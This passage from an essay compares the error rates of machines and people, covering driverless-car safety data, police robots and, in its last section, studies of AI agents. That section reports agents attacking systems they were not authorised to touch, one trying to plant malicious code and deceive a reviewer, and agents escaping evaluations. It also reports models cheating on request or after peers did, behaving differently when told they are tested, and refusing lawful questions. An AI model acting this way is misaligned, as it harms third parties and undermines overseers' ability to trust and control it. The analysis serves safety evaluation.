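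Axon, which makes the Taser, announced in 2022 that it would develop a Taser-armed drone to stop mass shootings, then paused the work. Ghost Robotics has demonstrated a robot carrying a firearm. Isaacs and colleagues call the existing regulation "anemic" and consider whether the laws on officers' conduct could extend to robots. *Global Perspectives on Addressing Police Misconduct with Robocops (2026)* was still proposing model rules in May 2026, based on responsible use, accountability and openness.

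Others would stop the work for now, but disagree about how much of it. The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University, wants a moratorium on police using robots to deploy force, including less-lethal force. It says that police face too little oversight and liability for this to be safe, and that researchers need to learn more about how such robots affect people. Asaro asks researchers not to design robots that use violent force. *No Justice, No Robots (2023)* goes further and supports calls for roboticists to refuse all collaboration with the police.

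Simulator trials could go ahead under the Policing Project's moratorium, because no armed robot would meet the public. They would be harder to reconcile with Asaro's, because someone would first have to build software that decides when to use force. Testers could still run human officers through the scenarios and publish how often the officers make each kind of error. That would give cities a baseline and might improve police training even if nobody ever armed a robot.

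## Road safety and the better-than-human standard

Driverless cars provide the best evidence so far on whether a machine can do a dangerous job better than people. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. No robot that uses force has a comparable record. Two much earlier studies from RAND, an American research organisation, estimated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are safer than human drivers, and how many more people might die if the cars were kept off the roads until they were nearly perfect.

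### How far a car must drive to prove its safety

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock started from the 2013 American record of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven. They calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to establish three things with 95% confidence.

| What the cars have to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
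|---|---|---|
| Their rate is no higher than people's, if they have no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| What their rate is, to within 20%, if it is about the same as people's | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Their rate is lower than people's, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The top row is the 3/n bound applied to miles. The bottom row comes from this formula, where H is the human rate per mile and λ is the cars' true rate:

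```
n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ)]²
```

The 1.645 and 0.842 serve the same purposes as the 1.96 and 0.84 in the police example. Small improvements are again very hard to prove. If self-driving cars had a death rate only 5% lower than people's, the cars would have to drive 215 billion miles to prove it.

Kalra and Paddock estimated that a hypothetical fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. The mileage figures still hold, but the 500-year estimate is out of date. Waymo drove about 215 million miles between the end of January 2025 and the end of June 2026, which would have taken that fleet nearly ten years.

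They also assumed that the rate for human drivers was known exactly and constant, though they warned that it would change. The American death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars had become safer. A machine that was safer than human drivers in 2013 might therefore no longer be safer than them in 2030.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, one engineer objects that this reasoning assumes nothing is known about a car except how far it has driven, whereas its makers would also have evidence from design and testing. The engineer still thinks strong claims are hard to prove, because confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence was justified before it.

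### What waiting for near-perfect cars would cost

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model that Nidhi Kalra built with David Groves. In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They are about 90% safer by 2035, and after 40 years they account for 80% of all miles. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other scenario, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, but the cars have saved only 580,000 lives by 2070, so about 520,000 more people die than in the first scenario.

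Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and introducing driverless cars early saved more lives in the long term in all of them. This result depends on assumptions about how fast people will adopt the cars and how fast the cars will improve. RAND explains that users supply these assumptions and the model calculates the resulting deaths. The most important assumption is that the cars improve mainly by being driven widely. If engineers could make them much safer without that, far fewer lives would be lost by waiting. Kalra's husband was president of a company developing driverless vehicles at the time. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the report.

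The larger difficulty is acting on the two studies together. In Kalra and Groves's model, releasing cars that are only 10% safer than people saves lives in the long term, but under Kalra and Paddock's formula it would take about 51 billion miles of driving to show that a car's death rate was 10% lower. A regulator who relied on the model could easily approve a car that was 10% less safe than people and not find out for years. Kalra said that researchers still needed a way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

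She also thought the cars should probably be introduced when they were somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a public backlash after one bad crash could stop the industry. In 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a woman 20 feet after a human driver had hit her. Cruise has since closed, but Waymo has kept expanding.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

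Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars' crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault, but leaves out those in which nothing touched the Waymo car or the Waymo car was legally parked.

| Crashes up to June 2026 | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
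|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any airbag deployed | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Injury, involving a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from the reductions Waymo reports. The intervals follow from those counts, assuming that the human rate is known exactly and that crashes are independent of one another.

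*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the latest peer-reviewed version, covers 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. The largest reduction relative to the human benchmarks was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer crashes with injuries (95% interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer with airbag deployments (76% to 98%).

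Most of the work in such a study is constructing the human baseline. Waymo's researchers take police-reported crashes and miles driven from the counties where the taxis operate, leaving out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where the taxis drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. They also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Only the second rate is comparable with the rate for a fleet, which counts each of its own crashed cars.

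About 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to allow for this. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. They do not adjust for time of day because nobody has suitable data on human mileage by hour. None of the cities gets much snow.

The human baseline also explains most of the variation between cities. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, but only 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Its own rates are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles, while the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49. Comparing the Los Angeles cars with San Francisco's drivers would make them look much safer without any change in the cars' performance.

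### What independent researchers found

Waymo's employees did much of this research, so a check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Most were too minor. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that met this standard, a rate 68% lower than human drivers had in the same places and years. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

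IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, where Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes. The two studies cover different years and count different crashes, and judgements about which minor crashes people report could easily differ between cities. The studies agree closely on injury crashes overall, with reductions of 81% and 82%, so the evidence on injuries is much firmer than the evidence on minor collisions.

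These results are weak evidence about other companies' safety. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes by Cruise and 10 by Zoox, but could not calculate their crash rates because the law does not require companies to disclose their mileage. Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily. A company with a poor record would have less reason to disclose it, so Waymo's results may not be typical of driverless cars.

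Other criticism concerns harm that crash counts leave out. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) mentions taxis that passed school buses, parked in bike lanes and blocked emergency vehicles. It also mentions one that hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica in 2026. If a stalled taxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the death isn't counted as a crash. This is the closest thing in driving to wrongful restraint, because the car causes harm by failing to move.

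### Why the record cannot yet settle deaths

Waymo says that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths, and it does not report them separately. The three crashes in the top row of the table include any fatal ones, except where Waymo could not get a police report. At the 2013 national rate, human driving over the same distance would have led to about three deaths. With numbers this small, Waymo's death rate could be much lower than that of human drivers or about the same.

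The 271.3 million miles are almost the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure is enough only if nobody dies. If Waymo's true death rate were a fifth of the human rate, the chance of no deaths in 275 million miles would be only about 55%. Waymo would need to drive roughly 580 million miles to have an 80% chance of proving the improvement.

Waymo's researchers have also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software replacing each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but a simulation of old crashes cannot include new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

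### The British standard of a careful and competent driver

Nearly all these comparisons use an average that includes drunk drivers. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States. If drunk drivers drove very few of the miles, and none of those crashes would have happened without alcohol, the death rate for everyone else would be about 59% of the average. A car 20% safer than average would then be about a third more dangerous than a sober driver. The real gap would be smaller, since some of those crashes would have happened anyway.

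British law sets a higher standard. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must write a statement of safety principles to help them decide which vehicles may drive themselves. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the statement must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that Britain's roads are safer with them than without them. The phrase "careful and competent" comes from the standard British courts already use to judge human driving, so a machine can't pass merely because many people drive badly.

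The two aims can conflict. A car that drives slightly worse than a careful driver would fail the first aim, even if only drunk people used it and it saved hundreds of lives by driving them home. A car that drives as well as a careful driver would meet the first aim but could fail the second if most of its passengers would otherwise have taken a train.

The principles are not yet final. The government published ten draft principles on 17 June 2026 and consulted on them until 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. A ministerial statement, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, groups the behaviour of a careful and competent driver under five themes: controlling the vehicle, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, dealing with other road users, and adapting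 to road conditions. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final version to go to Parliament in 2027.

All five themes concern behaviour rather than crash rates, which makes sense because nobody knows how many miles careful people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. Waymo gives the same reason for comparing its cars with all drivers. Some of its simulations do use a model of a careful driver, one who is unimpaired and watching the danger. A study of insurance claims also compared Waymo's cars with newer cars driven by people. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims, so better vehicles alone do not explain its record.

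### When a lower error rate means more harm

A machine that makes fewer mistakes per use can still do more harm in total if people use it more often. Suppose a city's police officers use force wrongly in 5 of every 1,000 encounters, and robots would do so in 1.

| | Encounters | Wrongful uses of force per 1,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 10,000 | 5 | 50 |
| Robots | 100,000 | 1 | 100 |

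Per encounter, the robots use wrongful force a fifth as often as officers, but the city uses them in ten times as many encounters, so wrongful uses of force double from 50 to 100. If robots took over only the officers' 10,000 encounters, there would be 10 wrongful uses of force, 40 fewer than with officers. The other 90 come from encounters that would not have happened without robots. A city could therefore keep the benefit by limiting robots to calls that officers would have answered. To justify more encounters than that, it would have to show that they prevented enough crime to outweigh the extra wrongful force.

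Waymo gets the equivalent calculation wrong when it says that its cars could increase crashes only by increasing total driving by more than 80%. If its crash rate is a fifth of the human rate, the number of crashes stays the same when its cars replace one human mile for every five they drive. If they replaced all human driving, total mileage would have to grow fivefold before crashes rose, but if they replaced none, every mile they drove would add to the number of crashes.

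The effect on safety also depends on what the taxis replace. Streetsblog cites an estimate by the transport researcher Todd Litman that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers. Even if Waymo cut the risk of death by 80%, which nobody has shown, a passenger who switched from a bus would face about twice the risk they faced on the bus. Streetsblog also reports that Waymo's taxis spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars.

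### Errors that every copy shares

Two systems with the same average error rate can have very different worst cases. If a power cut turns off every traffic light in a city while 10,000 human drivers are on the road, and each independently has a 1% chance of crashing, there will be about 100 crashes, and almost certainly between 60 and 140. If the cars instead all run the same software, and there is a 1% chance that it has a fault that makes every car crash when the lights go out, the average is still 100. But there is now a 99% chance of no crashes and a 1% chance of 10,000, which is more than any city's ambulances could handle.

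The possibility of a shared fault also makes a good record less informative. The intervals in the Waymo table treat each crash as an independent event, so they cannot account for a fault that has not yet appeared. Waymo also combines results from many versions of its software, and a new version might contain a fault that older ones lacked. However, engineers can repair every copy of shared software at once. If a fault made taxis pass stopped school buses, one update could correct the whole fleet, whereas human drivers have to learn the rule one at a time.

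### Harm that moves to a different group

An average can also improve when many people gain and a few lose. Suppose that human drivers injure 1,000 pedestrians a year in a city, 20 of them in wheelchairs. Driverless cars cut injuries to other pedestrians by 80%, from 980 to 196, but often fail to recognise wheelchairs and injure 60 wheelchair users. Total injuries fall by 74%, but wheelchair users are three times as likely to be hurt as before. A company whose cars make up a twentieth of the city's traffic would injure about three wheelchair users a year, compared with one at human rates, and that difference could be due to chance.

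Waymo's published results show no sign of this for the groups they cover. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all have far fewer injuries, and Kusano and colleagues found no significant increase in any of 11 types of crash. But some types were rare. In Waymo's latest figures, its cars had 9 head-on crashes with airbag deployments when human drivers would have had about 13, which is too few to tell whether the cars are better or worse. The categories also describe crashes rather than victims, so they cannot show whether the cars are equally safe for children, wheelchair users or people with dark skin.

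Careful drivers could also lose. If a self-driving car is safer than the average driver but less safe than a sober, attentive one, switching to it reduces a drunk driver's risk of crashing but increases a careful driver's. The British standard, unlike a test against the average driver, protects careful drivers from that added risk.

### Opponents who look for weaknesses

Most people on the road try to avoid crashes, so past mileage is a reasonable guide to future driving as long as the cars and roads stay much the same. It might no longer be if someone tried to cause crashes, and Kalra and Paddock list cyberattacks among the new dangers that driverless cars might bring.

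A robot that uses force would face opponents from its first day. Suppose its software mistakes a certain folded umbrella for a rifle, but this happens only once in 10,000 encounters in trials, and the robot easily outperforms the officers it is compared with. Someone who discovered the weakness could hand out 500 of those umbrellas at a demonstration. The error rate from the trials would then no longer predict how often the robot makes mistakes, because an opponent would be choosing the situations, and every robot of that model would have the same weakness. Testers would have to pay people to look for such faults, and report the findings separately from the average error rate.

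### What carries over to the use of force

The methods carry over well to police and military machines. A police force or army could match the human baseline to the place and type of work, as Waymo does, and check a company's claims independently, as IIHS does. It should also make suppliers disclose how often their machines operate, because nobody can calculate a rate without that figure. Proving that the machines cause fewer deaths would be even harder than on the road, because wrongful killings are rare and existing records often miss them.

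Machines can beat average people at a hard perceptual task, but this finding applies only partly to military robots. When Arkin wrote about his ethical governor, he had to assume that perception would improve. Waymo's cars show that it can, at least in a few cities without much snow. But a car in an unusual situation can contact a human agent for advice, and an enemy who jammed the signal would deprive a military robot of that help. A car also has to predict where a pedestrian will walk, which is easier than judging whether he intends to kill someone.

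The biggest difference is that weapons harm people on purpose, while harm on the road is accidental. Every crash is unwelcome, so researchers can count crashes and treat fewer as better. Fewer shootings are not always better, because wrongly holding fire can also get people killed, so someone has to judge each case before counting it. Some wrongful shootings do resemble crashes. A robot might mistake a phone for a gun, much as a car might mistake a cyclist for a shadow, and better perception would help both. But if the robot has identified its target correctly, its designers intended the killing, and Sparrow's and Heyns's objections apply to it in a way that they do not apply to a self-driving taxi.

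Kalra and Groves's argument for deploying self-driving cars early is the hardest to transfer to weapons. It depends on human drivers causing tens of thousands of deaths a year that the cars could begin to prevent, and on the cars improving as they drive. A weapon that improved this way would learn partly from the people it had wrongly killed. An army could instead run the software alongside soldiers, without letting it control a weapon, and compare what it would have done with what they did. Its mistakes would then hurt nobody, although it would learn more slowly than from real use and could not observe how an enemy would respond to its choices.

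## How lawfully current AI agents behave

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act over many steps, for example by running programs, sending messages or searching the web. In 2026 testers caught several agents attacking computers that nobody had authorised them to touch. Almost none of this evidence compares agents with people doing the same work. The best experiment that does tested cheating for money. People behaved better than the models, but the models were from 2023 and 2024.

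### Attacks on targets outside the task

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, set agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that agents took without permission on the live internet, against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
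|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the reviewer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and had given the agents open internet access, so these are not rates for ordinary use. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the rules, but agents went out of bounds in other runs where they had the instructions they needed. No human group did the exercise, so nobody knows how often professional security testers would have done the same.

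The figure of 19 is also hard to interpret. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The same events could be counted as 19 violations, ten bad runs or a few connected episodes.

Breaches of the rules of engagement also count under the 2008 goal, and an AI agent's closest equivalent to these rules is the list of systems it may touch. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but did not cover how they could use the internet. Such incomplete orders would not excuse a person much, since planting malicious code in a stranger's project might be a crime whatever that person's employer had said.

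AISI later ran a test entirely inside a simulation, again with the filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. Astra still occasionally carried out such attacks after AISI reworded the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

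Astra often asked for permission first, which the other two models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. Some employees might have read the reply the same way, but we can't tell how many without a human comparison group.

OpenAI reports the opposite ranking of the two newer models from its own tests, with Astra better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's figures for going beyond the authorised target as 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra. OpenAI also says that Astra takes fewer unauthorised or destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work. OpenAI has an interest in the result, but the two sets of figures could both be correct because the tasks differ. Neither set gives a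 general rate of misconduct for Astra.

Agents have also broken into real systems outside AISI's tests. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal evaluation and breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during evaluations. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for Medicare statistics. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI and a second independent tester disclosed further cases on the same day in August. The rate of such break-ins is unknown because nobody has published how many comparable jobs agents finished without incident.

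### Instructions to cheat

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave people and machines the same instructions. In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent that would report ten die rolls for them, and higher reported numbers earned them more money. Another 975 people acted as agents and had a financial incentive to follow the instructions. The researchers also tested GPT-4 as an agent, and later added GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A second experiment, with 869 human agents, replaced the dice with a tax return. The agent declared somebody's earnings, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross.

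People and models overwhelmingly complied with instructions to be honest. People carried out roughly 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, which meant reporting a six every time or declaring no income. The models carried out about 60% of these instructions in the tax experiment and 95% in the die-roll experiment.

A warning could reduce the cheating, depending on its wording and position. In the die-roll experiment, three of the four models still cheated most of the time after a general reminder about fairness and integrity. The most effective warning came at the end of the user's instructions and said that the model was not permitted to misreport the rolls under any circumstances. An employer comparing staff with a model could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the warning used.

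The experiments measure obedience to a dishonest request, so they provide little evidence about whether a model would break a rule on its own initiative. Neither task involved a real crime, and newer models may refuse more often. But obedience matters to an employer because a dishonest manager needs someone willing to carry out the request, and these results suggest that the models were more likely than people to comply.

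Machines may also change how the people in charge of them behave. When people reported their own die rolls, about 95% were honest. When they set a machine's goal on a dial running from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, only about 15% chose maximum accuracy. An office could therefore become less honest after buying an agent, even if the agent cheated only when asked.

An agent's teammates also affect how lawfully it behaves. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put 1,260 agents, using seven models, into teams of three and gave them coding tasks that they could not solve honestly. When a teammate broke the rules, 66.2% of agents cheated, more than when the teammate stayed silent. The cheats were also more likely to claim that cheating was normal (13.7% compared with 3.4%). Impossible tasks probably make cheating more common than it would be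 in ordinary work, and the experiment had no human teams.

### War games and the laws of war

An older experiment, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), compared language models with national security experts. 214 experts, in 48 teams, played a two-move war game about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated teams playing the same game. For 16 of the 21 possible actions, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. These comparisons could have missed small differences.

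All three models were more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use a new AI weapon for automated targeting. But the game cannot show who acted more lawfully, because its designers made sure that no action was clearly best and did not score the choices against the laws of war. They also asked the models to imitate human teams rather than asking what the models themselves would do. The imitation was poor in at least one respect, because describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the models' choices.

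*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured models against a legal standard but had no human players. Drinkall ran 90 simulated conflicts, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each conflict, one model controlled six countries for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. Five of the actions were strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and appear to violate the rule of distinction.

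| Model | Conflicts with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 |

The percentages sound worse than the averages because each conflict gave a model many chances to go wrong. Six countries could each take up to three actions on each of 14 turns, for a total of 252. If Llama used all 252, about 1.4% were strikes on civilian targets. That would still be an appalling rate for an army, but Drinkall notes that the list of available actions may have encouraged aggression, since half of the options were strikes. He also says that his study has no baseline for acceptable behaviour, and suggests that future work compare the models' targeting with people's.

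The strikes also grew more harmful as the conflicts went on. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate how many civilians each type of strike would kill. For strikes on civilian targets, or on targets such as bridges that have both civilian and military uses, the average estimate rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test with only one decision would not have shown this increase.

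Models do much better when a request is openly illegal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes experiments in which eight models received 322 requests to help violate the laws of war. Most of the models refused more than 90%, and GPT-4o refused more than 98%. Yet GPT-4o struck civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulated conflicts. A request for help with killing civilians is plainly illegal, whereas the simulation listed the refugee camp as one of many options.

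A high refusal rate is weak evidence of lawful conduct. *WARBENCH* (2026) scored models' decisions in 136 military scenarios against the laws of war and found that refusal rates did not track compliance. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest compliance score, 92.0%, and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B scored 31.0%. Without officers' scores on the same scenarios, we cannot tell whether 92.0% is better than a trained officer would do.

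Refusal can also be an error. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) treats any refusal to answer a question about lawful military conduct as a failure. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 almost never refused, but DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine categories of military doctrine. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused questions about when troops may fire, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered its safety training. If a commander needed that advice to protect civilians, the refusal could contribute to wrongful restraint.

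A model can also obey the law and still act badly. *Blind Refusal* (2026) examines requests for help evading rules that have lost their moral authority. In one example, a volunteer who leaves water in a desert for refugees asks for help getting around a new law that bans this. GPT-5.4 Mini Thinking refuses, though many people would side with the volunteer.

### When a model recognises a test

AISI says the main limitation of its Astra results is that the model may have detected signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour, according to Help Net Security.

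In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war to make another government change its policy. In half of the 12,800 trials, he added one sentence telling the model that this was a test of its alignment with human values. On a scale of 0 to 100, average willingness was 20.72 without the sentence and 7.29 with it, and every model was less willing with it.

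The models' apparent priorities changed too. Without the sentence, the chance of winning had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models. With it, civilian deaths had the largest effect on the answers of 12. The change occurred mainly because the models gave less weight to the chance of winning and to public support for the war. Evidence that they gave more weight to civilian deaths was mixed.

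The experiment shows that an evaluator can get a much more reassuring result without any change in the model. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone, and they might have taken the sentence as a hint about what kind of answer he wanted. Because he told them about the test, the experiment does not show how often models recognise a test unaided. It also does not show whether they would act as they answered.

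The effect could reverse a comparison with people. Suppose staff break a rule in 4% of jobs. An agent breaks it in 1% of the jobs it recognises as tests and 6% of all others, and it recognises 80% of the tests. Its measured rate would be:

```
(0.8 × 1%) + (0.2 × 6%) = 2%
```

In tests, the agent would seem to break the rule half as often as the staff (2% against 4%), but in real work it would break it 50% more often than they do (6%). More tests of the same kind would make the 2% estimate more precise but no closer to 6%. Staff may also behave better when they know someone is watching, but the two effects would cancel out only if they were the same size.

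Recognising a test can also make an agent's conduct look worse, because an agent that believes it is in a simulation may attack a target thinking nobody can get hurt. AISI could not establish when the agents in the July incident understood that their targets were real, and its evidence so far is mixed. The 29.2% for Astra could therefore be higher or lower than the rate for real targets under the same conditions. Chupilkin recommends testing models with and without obvious signs of evaluation and reporting both results.

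### Comparing agents with human staff

To find out whether an agent would break the rules less often than the staff who maintain its customer database, a company should give both the same jobs and the same written instructions. A few of the jobs should be impossible to finish within the rules, as sometimes happens in real work. If there are more than a few, the test will mostly measure behaviour under unusual pressure. The jobs should also vary widely, because every copy of the agent may share the same weakness.

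The people and the agent need the same accounts, tools and permissions, and the agent should have the safeguards it would have in use. Even then, a difference in skill can give them different opportunities. In December 2026, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had taken control of a well-defended simulated network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. An ordinary database administrator who leaves a locked file alone may be unable to open it, whereas a newer agent might be choosing not to. The company could include security specialists in the human group so that at least some of the people had the same opportunities as the agent.

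Incentives are the hardest condition to match between staff and agents. Staff may want a bonus and fear dismissal or prosecution. An agent fears neither in any ordinary sense, but its developer may have trained it to finish tasks. The company can at least give both the same credit for admitting that a job is impossible. The company should also keep the normal consequences of misconduct in place for staff, since they are part of why people obey rules at work.

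Finally, the company has to be equally likely to notice violations by staff and by the agent. Suppose that over the same number of jobs, staff break the rules 40 times and the company discovers a quarter of the cases, while the agent breaks them 20 times and the company finds every case in its logs. The company would record 10 violations by staff and 20 by the agent, so the agent would seem to break the rules twice as often as staff when it actually broke them half as often. But logs help only if somebody reads them. The unsanctioned actions in AISI's exercise began on 25 July, and its security team noticed them on 28 July.

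Recording everything that staff do would invade their privacy and probably change their behaviour. It might be better to plant the same opportunities for misconduct in the work given to staff and to AI agents, such as a confidential file that would make a job easier, and check afterwards who had opened it. The company would then know how many opportunities each group had as well as how many it took. Many companies already test staff in a similar way with fake phishing emails.
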